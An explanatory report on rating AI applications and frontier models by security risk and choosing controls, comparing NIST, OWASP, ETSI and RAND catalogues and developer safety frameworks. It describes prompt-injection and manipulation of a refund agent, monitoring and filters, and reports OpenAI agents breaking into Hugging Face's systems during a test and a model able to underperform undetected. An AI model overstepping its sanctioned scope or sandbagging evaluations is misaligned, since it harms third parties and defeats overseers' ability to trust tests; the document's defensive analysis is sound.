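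Passing the request to a more powerful agent could reopen the gap. Srivastava proposes that an agent acting for another have no authority that the other lacks. A payroll agent acting for the booking assistant could then look up leave dates but not salaries, even though it can read both when it works for the payroll manager.

A high-tier system can also become riskier without any change to permissions. Suppose the payroll agent starts to read notes that the booking assistant has copied from outside visitors' emails. Strangers can now put text in front of the payroll agent, which increases its exposure. Whoever connects two systems should therefore review the tiers of both.

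### When a system's tier should rise

The shop's managers are tired of approving refunds for expensive items, so they raise the agent's limit from $50 to $1,000 per refund. They keep the maximum of 100 refunds a day, so the most the agent can pay out in a day rises from $5,000 to $100,000.

| Basis | $50 limit | $1,000 limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Moderate | Moderate | Losing $100,000 would be serious, but the shop would survive |
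| Authority | Low | Moderate | The agent can pay out 20 times as much in a day |
| Exposure | High | High | The same people can write to it |
| Attacker strength | Low | Moderate | Refunds of $1,000 make the agent worth an organised gang's time |
| Tier | Moderate | High | Exposure and attacker strength are now both at least moderate |

The agent's tier rises because a larger prize attracts stronger attackers to a system that anyone can reach. If the shop had rated the agent by harm alone, the tier would not have changed. The managers could instead let the agent approve refunds up to $50 alone and send larger ones to an employee, but that would keep the agent's authority low only if the employee really checked the requests. Srivastava suggests measuring this by planting known errors in a realistic workload and counting how many the reviewer catches.

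A jump from $50 to $1,000 is easy to notice. If managers instead raised the refund limit by $25 every month, no single change might seem large enough to trigger a review, but the limit would pass $900 in three years. Srivastava acknowledges that his method does not model how small changes add up, and he recommends capping their total. The shop could record the refund limit each time it rates the agent, then rate the agent again once that limit has doubled.

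A new model can also raise a system's tier even if its permissions stay the same. Suppose an internal assistant has a tool for running commands on a server, and reviewers rated its authority low because the old model could manage only simple lookups. A more capable model might use the same tool to change the server's settings. The reviewers should not have relied on the old model's lack of skill, since the tool always allowed those changes. A new model may also accept images or web pages that the old one could not read, which increases the system's exposure.

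Some tier reviews should therefore happen when a system changes instead of on a set date. Likely triggers include a new model, tool, data source or connection, a higher spending limit and a new group of users. The review can be short, and the tier will often stay the same. The Department of Veterans Affairs made the mistake of moving its patient-advocate system to a new cloud platform without reassessing the system's rating.

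A new use can also change the legal class. If the shop started using its agent to judge which customers could be trusted to pay in instalments, the agent would be assessing people's creditworthiness, which is a listed use. Once the high-risk rules apply, the shop could take on the legal duties of the system's provider. The European Commission explains that, under the Act, these duties can pass to a business that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk.

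## Which controls follow from the tier of an AI application?

An AI application in a higher tier should have more controls, and its security should depend less on the model behaving well. Several organisations publish catalogues of AI controls, but most sort them by type of AI, phase of development or the organisation's role instead of by risk. An organisation that has assigned a system to a tier therefore still has to work out which controls that tier requires.

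### NIST's AI overlays

NIST's overlay project will adapt SP 800-53, its general catalogue of controls, to five uses of AI:

- Generative AI, such as an assistant built on a large language model
- Predictive AI, such as software that screens job applications
- A single agent, such as an office assistant that creates calendar entries, an example that the news site ExecutiveGov takes from NIST's concept paper
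- Several agents that work together
- The work of AI developers, including how they protect model weights

To write an overlay, NIST takes its published list of attacks on AI, finds the SP 800-53 controls that counter them and notes which of these the moderate baseline already contains. It then tailors the controls to the use. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, this can mean modifying a control, adding guidance on implementing it or filling in values that SP 800-53 leaves blank.

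An overlay can also add controls from outside the baseline. The January 2026 outline for predictive AI describes 11 sample controls, of which five are in the moderate baseline and six are additions. It names nearly 50 more as candidates. Three of the samples show how the tailoring works:

- *Impact Analyses* (CM-4) is in the baseline. Staff must work out what a change will do before they make it. NIST warns that a minor configuration change could significantly alter a model's behaviour, so the analysis should also cover machine-learning libraries, data pipelines and the model's behaviour.
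- *Vulnerability Monitoring and Scanning* (RA-5) is in the baseline too, but SP 800-53 leaves the timing of scans blank. The outline suggests scanning at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals based on a risk assessment.
- *Prevent Exfiltration* (SC-7(10)) is an addition. It stops data from leaving a system without permission. The outline extends it to information that people could extract just by using the application, such as records from the training data.

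The outline starts from the moderate baseline, so a company with a low-tier menu chatbot and a high-tier payment agent would get the same overlay for both and have to adjust it on its own. NIST asked for comments on the assumption of a moderate baseline and may revise it.

The first public draft of the overlays is late. NIST planned to release it early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, then moved the date to between April and June 2026 in its January outline. In May, NIST's Victoria Pillitteri expected the predictive AI draft in the summer and the agent draft by early autumn, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026). On 20 October, NIST changed the project's abbreviation from COSAiS to COSIS to match its new name. In early December, NIST's project page still listed only the concept paper and the January outline,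 with no public draft of any overlay.

### How the other catalogues compare

Organisations that cannot wait for NIST can use other catalogues. Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) at MITRE, a US research organisation, matched AI threats to SP 800-53 controls in *SAFE-AI* because NIST had not yet done so. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* lists 36 controls for the design phase, and an appendix covers the rest of a system's life. OWASP publishes the AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS), a list of requirements for testers to check one by one. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes the AI Controls Matrix.

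The fifth catalogue is a European standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). It builds partly on a UK government code of practice, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

| Catalogue | Structure | What the controls are sorted by | Help with testing |
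|---|---|---|---|
| NIST overlays (unfinished) | SP 800-53 controls with added guidance | Type of AI | Agencies' existing ways of assessing SP 800-53 controls |
| SAFE-AI, by Kressel and colleagues | Threats matched to SP 800-53 controls | Threat, and the part of the system it affects | Interview questions with answers |
| RAND's guide | Short actions, each with a reason | Phase of the system's life, and what needs protection | Few entries specific enough to test as written |
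| OWASP AISVS 1.0 | 191 requirements in 12 chapters | Subject, with three levels | A wiki with audit steps and evidence to collect |
| Cloud Security Alliance AI Controls Matrix 1.1 | Controls with guidelines for implementing them | The organisation's role, such as application provider | Auditing guidelines that rely on professional judgement |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | 13 principles across five phases | Phase, and the organisation's role | A companion document on assessment |

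AISVS comes closest to a set of tiers. Level 1 is for every AI application, including low-risk internal tools. Level 2 is for customer-facing systems and those that handle personal data or make consequential decisions. OWASP recommends at least Level 2 for most production systems. Level 3 is for critical infrastructure and other systems that need to withstand sophisticated attacks.

A pre-release draft of the chapter on agents, *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, adds requirements at each level. At Level 1, the software that runs an agent must enforce a spending limit and hold back high-impact actions until a person approves them. At Level 2, each approval must also apply to one exact action, work only once and expire. Level 3 adds security tests of what happens when an agent gets stuck in a loop or exhausts its budget. According to Beard's *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, the final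 chapter still covers spending limits and human approval, though the details may differ from the draft.

ETSI's standard has no levels, so its requirements are the same for a menu chatbot and a payroll agent. The organisation running the system considers risk when it decides how to treat the threats it has found, taking into account the cost and its own risk tolerance. The standard separates requirements, marked "shall", from recommendations, marked "should". For example, it requires testing a system before deployment but recommends using independent testers.

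The catalogues also differ in how easily someone can test them. For example, to limit an agent to the access it needs, ETSI requires permissions to be "only provided as required for functionality", so an assessor first has to decide what the agent's function requires. The draft AISVS chapter requires the software around the agent to restrict which tools the agent can call and with what values, so a tester can try a forbidden call and see whether the software blocks it.

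RAND's entries vary more in how easily they can be checked. An assessor can easily check whether a computing site keeps its camera footage and access logs for 90 days, but "harden training systems" could mean many different things. The interview questions in SAFE-AI are useful for finding gaps that nobody has considered, but they mostly show what staff believe about a control. An administrator can sincerely describe a filter as working without knowing that it stopped last week.

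For a company building an ordinary AI application, AISVS is probably the best place to start because it has both levels and testable requirements. A federal agency has more reason to use SAFE-AI because its staff already work with SP 800-53. In SAFE-AI, Kressel and colleagues also advise treating a model that keeps learning as sensitive if it changes after exposure to sensitive information, because someone may be able to extract that information from it.

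### Controls that hold whatever the model does

If a customer persuades the refund agent to issue a $5,000 refund for a broken kettle, the payment system, which rejects any refund above $50, still blocks it. The limit holds even when the attacker has completely fooled the model, because ordinary software outside the model enforces it. Permission checks and network isolation work the same way.

Other controls depend on how the model behaves, such as training it to refuse certain requests or telling it in the prompt to ignore suspicious instructions. Filters that look for malicious text have a similar weakness, even when they run as separate programs, because they have to judge what text means and an attacker may find wording they misjudge.

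The two kinds of control also need very different amounts of testing. A few requests are enough to test the $50 limit, because the same code compares every amount with the same number. But a filter can pass a long test by luck. Even if it stops all 500 attacks in a test, the testers can be 95% confident only that it misses less than about 0.6% of similar attacks, since 0.994⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so they may do better than the testers.

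NIST also warned in an August blog post that "model-only" safeguards cannot yet handle the security problems of agents, and in October it published ten design principles. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that the principles separate what an agent is permitted to do from what it decides to try, and call for access decisions that follow fixed rules. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten. The draft AISVS chapter likewise requires application code or a policy engine, "never" the model, to make access decisions, but only from Level 2.

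External controls cannot prevent every failure. If a customer lies about a broken kettle to get a $40 refund, the payment system still receives a valid request. Only the agent's judgement, or a person's, could catch the lie. Permissions don't stop a chatbot from insulting customers or giving dangerous advice. Tight limits also make an agent less useful, since one that must ask before every action saves its owner little work.

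A practical way to balance filters against external controls is to assume that an attacker controls everything the model writes, then work out the worst result the external controls would still allow. For a low-tier system, that result should be tolerable even if every filter fails. If the worst result for a high-tier system isn't tolerable, the organisation should narrow the system's permissions or require approval for its most damaging actions before adding another filter. Filters can then reduce how often smaller problems happen.

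### Controls for the refund agent

The shop's original refund agent is in the moderate tier because it can read customers' addresses and orders. The shop could build a low-tier version by removing that access. This version would call a function that returns only whether the logged-in customer's order qualifies for a refund and how much it cost. The $50 limit and the maximum of 100 refunds a day would stay.

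The table gives a reasonable minimum for the low-tier version. It cites AISVS by chapter because requirement numbers changed between the draft and version 1.0.

| Threat | Control | Catalogue entry | The control passes if... |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer talks the agent into a large refund | The payment system rejects refunds above $50 and stops after 100 a day | OWASP AISVS, chapter 9 (agents) | It rejects a refund of $50.01, and the 101st refund of the day |
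| A customer claims a refund on someone else's order | The refund function takes the customer's identity from the login, not from the agent | OWASP AISVS, chapter 5 (access control) | A tester logged in as customer A cannot get a refund on customer B's order |
| Someone steals the agent's credentials | The agent's account can call only the eligibility check and the refund function | NIST AC-6 (least privilege) | The shop's systems refuse every other function that the tester tries with those credentials |
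| Someone changes the agent's prompt without telling anyone | A log records every change to the prompt | ETSI provision 5.2.4-3 | The live prompt matches the last version in the log |

The tester should send the $50.01 request straight to the payment system. If she made the request in the chat, the model might refuse, and she could conclude that the limit works even though nobody has switched it on.

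The high-tier version can refund up to $1,000 and reads accounts and past orders. It needs all the controls in the first table, with the refund limit changed to $1,000, and these as well:

| Threat | Control | Catalogue entry | The control passes if... |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gang claims refunds through many accounts | The payment system stops the agent's refunds at a total of $10,000 a day | OWASP AISVS, chapter 9 | With $9,900 already paid out that day, it rejects a refund of $200 |
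| An attacker changes a refund after an employee has approved it | An employee approves refunds above $500, and each approval works once, for one order and amount | OWASP AISVS, chapter 9 | The system rejects an approved $600 refund that a tester has changed to $900, and rejects a second use of the original approval |
| The employee approves requests without reading them | The approval screen shows the claim beside the customer's order history | ETSI provision 5.1.4-3 (human oversight) | The employee rejects at least 19 of 20 false claims mixed into a month's work |
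| The agent reveals another customer's address | The order database returns only the logged-in customer's records | OWASP AISVS, chapter 5 | A lookup with another customer's order number returns nothing |
| A hidden instruction makes the agent send data to an attacker | The agent's server can connect only to the model provider, the order database and the payment system | NIST SC-7(10) (prevent exfiltration) | The network blocks a dummy file that a tester tries to send elsewhere |
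| Staff discover an attack under way | A switch cancels the agent's credentials | OWASP AISVS, chapter 9 | The payment system refuses the agent's requests within a minute |
| Customers try tricks they found online | A filter screens messages before they reach the agent | OWASP AISVS, chapter 2 (input validation) | It stops at least 495 of 500 known attacks |

The daily cap does the most to limit theft. It cuts the agent's maximum daily payout from $100,000 to $10,000, even if every filter fails. The agent still belongs in the high tier, because the cap does not change its ratings for harm, exposure and attacker strength. Under the approval rule, the managers have to do some of the work they wanted to avoid, but only for the most expensive items.

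The shop had to invent the thresholds for two of these tests, because no catalogue establishes that 19 out of 20 is good enough for a reviewer or that 495 out of 500 is good enough for a filter. The shop should choose such numbers before it runs the tests, or it will be tempted to accept whatever result it gets. Even a perfect score for the filter would be little evidence of how it handles attacks that nobody has recorded yet.

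The shop would also need to tailor AISVS. The draft chapter requires a person to approve financial transfers, even at Level 1. Read literally, that would rule out the agent's automatic $50 refunds. OWASP's description of Level 2 also covers all customer-facing systems, so the low-tier version would face Level 2 requirements despite the small harm it can do. The shop can reasonably make exceptions, but it should record them with its reasons, such as the $5,000 daily limit on the low-tier version's payouts.

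### What the catalogues still lack

The catalogues overlap heavily. SP 800-53, ETSI's standard, RAND's guide and AISVS all include least privilege, in different words. A supplier whose customers ask for different catalogues may have to prove the same thing four times. It can save work by testing the control once, against the strictest wording, and recording which catalogue entries the result satisfies.

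Such a record goes out of date when a catalogue changes. Requirement 9.4.3 was about audit logs that nobody can secretly alter in the draft AISVS chapter, but in version 1.0 it is about replacing agents' credentials on a schedule. OWASP therefore asks people to cite the version along with the number. SAFE-AI's list of threats may omit newer attacks on agents, because it dates from April 2025 and relies on MITRE's database of attacks, which had a new release in August 2026, according to Vectra AI's *AI agent security*.

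Many of the tests are immature too. OWASP's wiki rates the maturity of testing tools and lists open research questions alongside its audit steps. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to use professional judgement because the technology and its regulation change quickly. Two auditors who follow this sensible advice could still reach different conclusions about the same system. ETSI requires developers to design systems that withstand attacks and unexpected inputs, but no finite set of tests can prove that a system does.

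There is also little evidence that reaching a given level reduces security incidents. Beard, whose employer sells security testing, presents AISVS as a way to prove that controls work. A successful test shows that a control worked under the conditions of the test, but not that Level 2 systems suffer fewer breaches than similar Level 1 systems. The levels currently rest on expert judgement.

Incident records alone could give a misleading answer. Organisations put their most attractive targets at Level 3, so those systems could suffer more attacks, and perhaps more breaches, even if the extra controls work well. Better monitoring would also reveal incidents that a Level 1 system might miss. A fairer comparison would test the same system under different controls. The shop, for example, could set up a copy of its refund agent with test accounts and fake money, have testers attack it for a week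 with Level 1 controls and a week with Level 2 controls, and compare how much they stole. It should use different but equally skilled testers each week if it can, because the same testers would learn from their first attempt.

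## How are security levels set for the most capable models?

The online shop rents its model, so it worries mostly about what the agent can do with the shop's money and data. The company that trained the model must protect the weights. Someone who copies them can run the model on their own computers without the developer's filters, usage limits or monitoring, and the developer cannot get the copy back. An attacker could also secretly alter the weights to plant behaviour that reaches every customer. Developers of the most capable models therefore consider what a stolen or altered model could do, decide which attackers they must stop, and choose controls to stop them.

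The security a model needs depends partly on who would want to steal it. If a model could help a person with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon, the main danger is a terrorist group, or a criminal who would sell to one, because a government with its own weapons programme would gain little from it. If a model could do most of the work of an AI research team, rival states would want it badly, and they have intelligence services to steal it. The theft of either model could be catastrophic, but the second needs protection against much stronger attackers.

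### RAND's five Security Levels

Most discussion of security levels for the most capable models uses a scale introduced in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), which is separate from RAND's guide for AI applications. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a model's weights and estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each one, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. It then defines five levels by the strongest attacker a system should withstand.

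| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of the attack | Example of a suitable control |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Multi-factor login and prompt software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Encrypted weights that stay on servers and off laptops |
| SL3 | Cybercrime gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Very few staff can read the weights, and a colleague must approve each access |
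| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Hardware that keeps the weights encrypted even while the model runs |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | An isolated network and purpose-built, tamper-resistant hardware |

The controls in the last column are examples, and a real system would need many more at every level. Unlike a NIST baseline, a Security Level describes a result, so a company could install every control in the table and still fall short of SL5 if a state agency found a way around them. Even a system that reaches SL5 isn't guaranteed to defeat such an operation, because the definition requires only that it "could plausibly" do so.

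Researchers have since tried to turn SL5 into something engineers can build. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is the first revision of a standard for AI data centres. It calls for requirements that fit AI development, allow for updates and slow researchers down as little as possible. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach SL5.

Gekker and colleagues argue for government help because AI companies face threats from states that no company can handle alone. The experts they consulted ranked hardware protection for weights in use fourth in importance and a tamper-proof module for storing weights eighth. Both were on a list of work still to do.

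Protecting the weights also does not protect the knowledge of how to train a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the scale to these techniques and identifies 44 ways to steal them. A company can lock its weights in a few data centres, but its techniques are spread across code, documents, messages and employees' memories. A thief may need only a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. In this report, RAND uses the five levels to describe protection and does not prescribe one for any company.

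### Which capabilities trigger which security

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework based on *capability thresholds*, the levels of ability at which a model needs stronger protection.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025), with a rewrite under way | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 (April 2026) |
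| Example of a threshold | Significant help to people with basic technical training in making chemical or biological weapons | High: similar help to novices. Critical: finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help | Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards |
| Security it triggers | At least the company's existing "ASL-3" protections | High: a published list of practices. Critical: no standard in the framework | A recommended level on RAND's scale |
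| Who decides | Anthropic. An oversight trust can request outside review of its risk reports | The chief executive or a delegate, on advice from an internal group. The board can reverse the decision | An internal governance body |
| If security is not ready | No automatic pause. The company publishes its reasoning about the risk | High: no release. Critical: development stops | No general release until the governance body approves the safety case |

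OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists security controls for High capability that would be familiar to a large company's security team, including least privilege, multi-factor login, round-the-clock monitoring and regular outside audits. The list refers to ISO 27001 and SP 800-53. It requires OpenAI to model threats from insiders and outsiders but does not specify how strong an attacker the controls must stop, so two companies could follow the whole list and reach different RAND levels.

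Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale more directly. In February 2025, it added recommended security levels to its framework, with SL2 for the thresholds on weapons and cyberattacks and SL3 or SL4 for those on automated AI research (Google DeepMind, 2025). This fits the idea that states would most want models that can automate AI research. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) introduced a stricter standard called "Security Level 2+". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review in the Frontier Risk newsletter, welcomes this but calls the new governance section thin because the company still relies on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

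Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry. For a model that could help a well-supported team make weapons far deadlier than COVID-19, it recommends industry-wide security roughly at SL4. For such a model, Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3, its existing standard, to more kinds of misuse. Both positions come from the February version of the policy, which Anthropic has updated several times since, most recently in July.

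Anthropic's plans for ASL-3 security, first described in October 2024, included temporary access to weights with a colleague's approval, fake weights as bait for intruders, and sweeps of its offices for listening devices (Anthropic, 2026). These controls would hinder a criminal gang. But the standard does not cover sophisticated insiders, so it falls short of the protection Anthropic recommends for more dangerous models.

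### Why the companies changed their promises

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a stronger commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), where it promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk below acceptable levels. The current policy doesn't include this promise, although the company says it remains free to pause.

Anthropic's reason is that the risk AI poses to the world depends on every developer. It argues that if one company pauses to improve its security while others continue with weaker protections, those others set the pace of development, and the company that paused loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet. It still promises to follow some of its industry recommendations if it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same.

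In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research centre GovAI considers it better for Anthropic to admit its constraints than to retain promises it would not honour. But GovAI is concerned that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It values the regular risk reports that Anthropic now publishes, though these still rely largely on the company's own account.

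An earlier change was narrower but harder to defend. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security has to stop. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. Anthropic first put ASL-3 into effect later that month. It called the revision minor, but an employee with deep technical knowledge and legitimate access is among the people best placed to steal weights. Anthropic may have concluded that no developer could yet stop such a person, but that would be a reason to say so rather than to call the change minor.

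OpenAI also may lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that this clause drew criticism when it appeared. OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has released such a model and judge that lowering its own requirements would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions limit how far OpenAI can go, but they still allow two companies to lower their standards in turn.

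RBC-Ukraine (2026), a news agency, reports that by the end of November 2026 OpenAI had called for shared rules under which leading developers would prove they have adequate safeguards before crossing each new threshold, partly so that cautious companies would not lose business. Anthropic makes much the same argument for government regulation.

### What happened when a model reached Critical

OpenAI's framework required the company to halt development of any model at the top level, Critical, until it had specified adequate safeguards and security, but the framework itself did not specify them. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out this gap, which began to matter in 2026.

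In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to strengthen its research environment. On 7 August, it concluded that Astra, a different model still in development, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It began requiring stricter isolation and monitoring for Astra and stopped any work on the model that did not meet the new rules, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

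OpenAI restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August. Four days later, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical. In expert-led tests, it had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer running it. OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient and released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists encryption of checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) among the security measures for Astra's development.

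The threshold clearly affected OpenAI, which left a significant amount of work on its best model idle because its security was not good enough, even though it was in a close commercial race. But the two-week pause followed a break-in, not a test result. OpenAI also had to write its new requirements and rebuild its research environment after the model already existed, which a framework of this kind should prevent.

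OpenAI also did not halt all development. Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls before the company had met all its new requirements. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet classified Astra as Critical, and that it had specified the new safeguards by the time it did. That reply fits the framework's wording, but it shows how much compliance depends on when a company chooses to make the classification official.

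OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described different protections for each stage of a model's life: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and defences against misuse and misbehaviour after release.

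### The European Union's security goal

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, each signatory sets a "Security Goal" that names the attackers its protections should stop. These must include outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects, given what its models can do now and may soon be able to do.

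The attackers the code names are closest to those of RAND's SL3, which covers criminal gangs and insiders, though the code does not use RAND's numbers. A company that expects a foreign intelligence service to target its weights should aim for SL4 or SL5. However, each company decides which attackers to expect, so a signatory that assumes weaker attackers can set an easier goal. The code also appears stricter than Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, because it includes insiders without excluding sophisticated ones.

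OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's public summary for the code, lists protections such as encryption, approval by several people and staff screening. It does not give a RAND level or describe how strong an attacker OpenAI expects. It covers any single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the Preparedness Framework covers only thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

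### Can a model cross a threshold unnoticed?

A thief can copy a half-trained model before its developer finishes testing what it can do. The tests can also miss abilities. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because users keep finding better ways to get results from it. When Anthropic reviewed its first year of testing, it found that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, though it considered the risk low.

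Testing has since become harder. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this was increasingly difficult to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. A model may also hide what it can do. When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to do badly on purpose, it could do so undetected. A low score is weaker evidence if the model can fake one, though this result does not show that Astra underperforms when nobody asks it to.

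Developers respond by applying stronger controls before they are sure a model needs them. Under the policy that Anthropic followed when it activated ASL-3, a model needed the stronger protections unless the company had established that it was far enough below the threshold. OpenAI took the same approach with Astra in August. This rightly puts the burden of proof on showing that weaker protections are enough, although some models that turn out to be harmless will get unnecessary security. The approach works only if the stronger controls are ready to switch on, and many of them were not ready for Astra.

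### Can outsiders check a company's level?

Companies do not publish the RAND security level they have reached, according to *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI. Keeping the details secret is fair, since a full description of the defences would help an attacker, but it means customers and regulators mostly have to take the company's word for its level.

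OpenAI has an ISO 27001 certificate and SOC 2 Type II audits, but neither tests whether its controls would stop a foreign intelligence service. Outside experts also tested Astra's abilities and its resistance to misuse, but neither kind of test requires trying to steal the model's weights.

Hired attackers could test how well the weights are protected. If ten skilled people spend three months trying to steal the weights and fail, that is useful evidence that the protection meets SL3. It is much weaker evidence for SL5, where the attacker may have 1,000 people, several years and techniques that are not publicly known. Nobody can simulate an attack of that size in full, so a claim to have reached SL5 will always rest partly on expert argument.

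Outside review could still increase. Anthropic's oversight trust can now request external reviews of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked methods for auditing AI companies seventh in importance, and specifications for top-tier security testing second in cost-effectiveness. Some of the paper's authors could profit from this work, but it is needed. Proposed "AI Assurance Levels" would grade how much confidence an outside audit can justify.

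### Is the highest security worth its cost?

Strong security makes research slower and more expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the new requirements caused "great cost and delays". Monitoring alone adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the monitored activity, so an experiment that needs $100,000 of computing to run its models would need about $20,000 more. Isolation also slows researchers, because they can no longer install any tool they like or connect freely to the internet.

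A company can reduce the cost by applying the strictest rules only where they matter. OpenAI reserves them for Astra and for work related to cyberattacks, and it moved its safety research into the new environment first. Anthropic planned to give researchers tools that let them work without direct access to the weights, which most experiments do not need. These savings will not be enough for SL5, and governments may have to pay for part of it, since the whole public benefits if a hostile state cannot get a dangerous model.

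A harder objection is that security loses much of its value once anyone can download an equally capable model. Suppose a company spends heavily to protect a model, and a competitor publishes the weights of one just as good eight months later. The spending has then kept that capability from the public for eight months. If the competitor instead keeps its weights private but guards them badly, thieves can steal those. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its security measures deliver their full benefit only if the industry adopts them widely, according to ConductAtlas, a site that summarises company policies.

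The EU's code accommodates the objection by exempting a model from its security commitment if at least one model with downloadable weights is more capable. This makes sense for theft, because nobody needs to steal a model that is less capable than one they can download for free.

But eight months can be valuable, because each month that attackers lack a similar model gives defenders more time to find and fix flaws. OpenAI planned to give selected testers early access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities, then expand access for defensive work. Securing any one model becomes less valuable over time, but the same data centre and controls go on to protect its successor, which is usually also ahead of anything public.

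The objection also applies only to keeping the weights secret. If an attacker alters the weights of a model that millions of people use, those people are in danger even if a similar model is available elsewhere. A developer could therefore reasonably relax its protection against copying once comparable weights are public, but it should keep its controls against unauthorized changes to the model.

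## How long does the result of a one-off assessment stay true?

The result of a point-in-time assessment holds until the system changes, something it depends on changes, or attackers learn something new. For an AI system that uses a hosted model, any of these can happen within days. Most assessment schemes run on cycles of one to three years. New York City, for example, accepts an independent bias audit of an AI hiring tool as evidence for up to a year, as Facchini notes in *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026).

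### What common assessments cover

| Assessment | What the result describes | When the next one is usually due |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | The parts of a system that testers attacked, over a few days or weeks | After a year or a major change |
| SOC 2 Type I | The design and implementation of a company's controls on one date | Often within a year, as a Type II |
| SOC 2 Type II | How the controls operated over a period, commonly 12 months | A year later |
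| ISO/IEC 27001 or 42001 certificate | How the organisation manages security or AI | A smaller audit every year and a full one every third year |
| Traditional US federal authorization | A system's controls when assessors examined them | Three years later, or after a significant change |

In a *penetration test*, specialists attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses and learn how easily someone could exploit them. The UK government's *Vulnerability and penetration testing* guidance tells teams to test often while they build a service, especially during major code changes, and to bring in outside testers before the service handles real users' data. Testers often work on a copy of the system, and their findings apply to the live version only as far as the two match. The UK Health Security Agency's *Penetration testing* therefore says the copy should closely mirror the live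 system.

In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines how a service company protects its customers' data. A Type II report can cover six to 18 months, according to Wolf & Company's *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports*. Wolf & Company advises customers who receive only a Type I report to ask why the supplier chose it. One good reason is a merger that changed the supplier's controls so much that it had to start again.

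Even a Type II report describes the past. Suppose a supplier's report covers January to December 2026 and reaches customers in February 2027. A customer who relies on it in November 2027 has no evidence from an auditor about the previous ten months.

Certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, follow the same three-year cycle as those for ISO/IEC 27001. Smaller yearly checks, called *surveillance audits*, sample parts of the organisation's policies and procedures. A company could replace the model behind its chatbot the day after a surveillance audit and keep its certificate, as long as it followed its own procedure for making changes.

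US federal agencies traditionally had to renew each system's authorization at least every three years. Since the mid-2010s, federal policy has let them move to "ongoing authorization", in which officials review the risk as new monitoring results arrive.

### Why organisations still rely on them

A good assessor can study one system in depth and notice problems that nobody thought to put on a checklist. The UK government's guidance gives the example of an attacker who gets a contact centre to change the email address on someone's account, then uses the website's forgotten-password function to take it over. The contact centre and the website might each pass when tested separately, but a person who considers them together is more likely to see the problem.

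Auditors can also examine material that a company will not publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for giving independent experts secure access to AI developers' training processes, governance records and staff. The paper argues that outsiders have good reason to distrust companies that check their own work.

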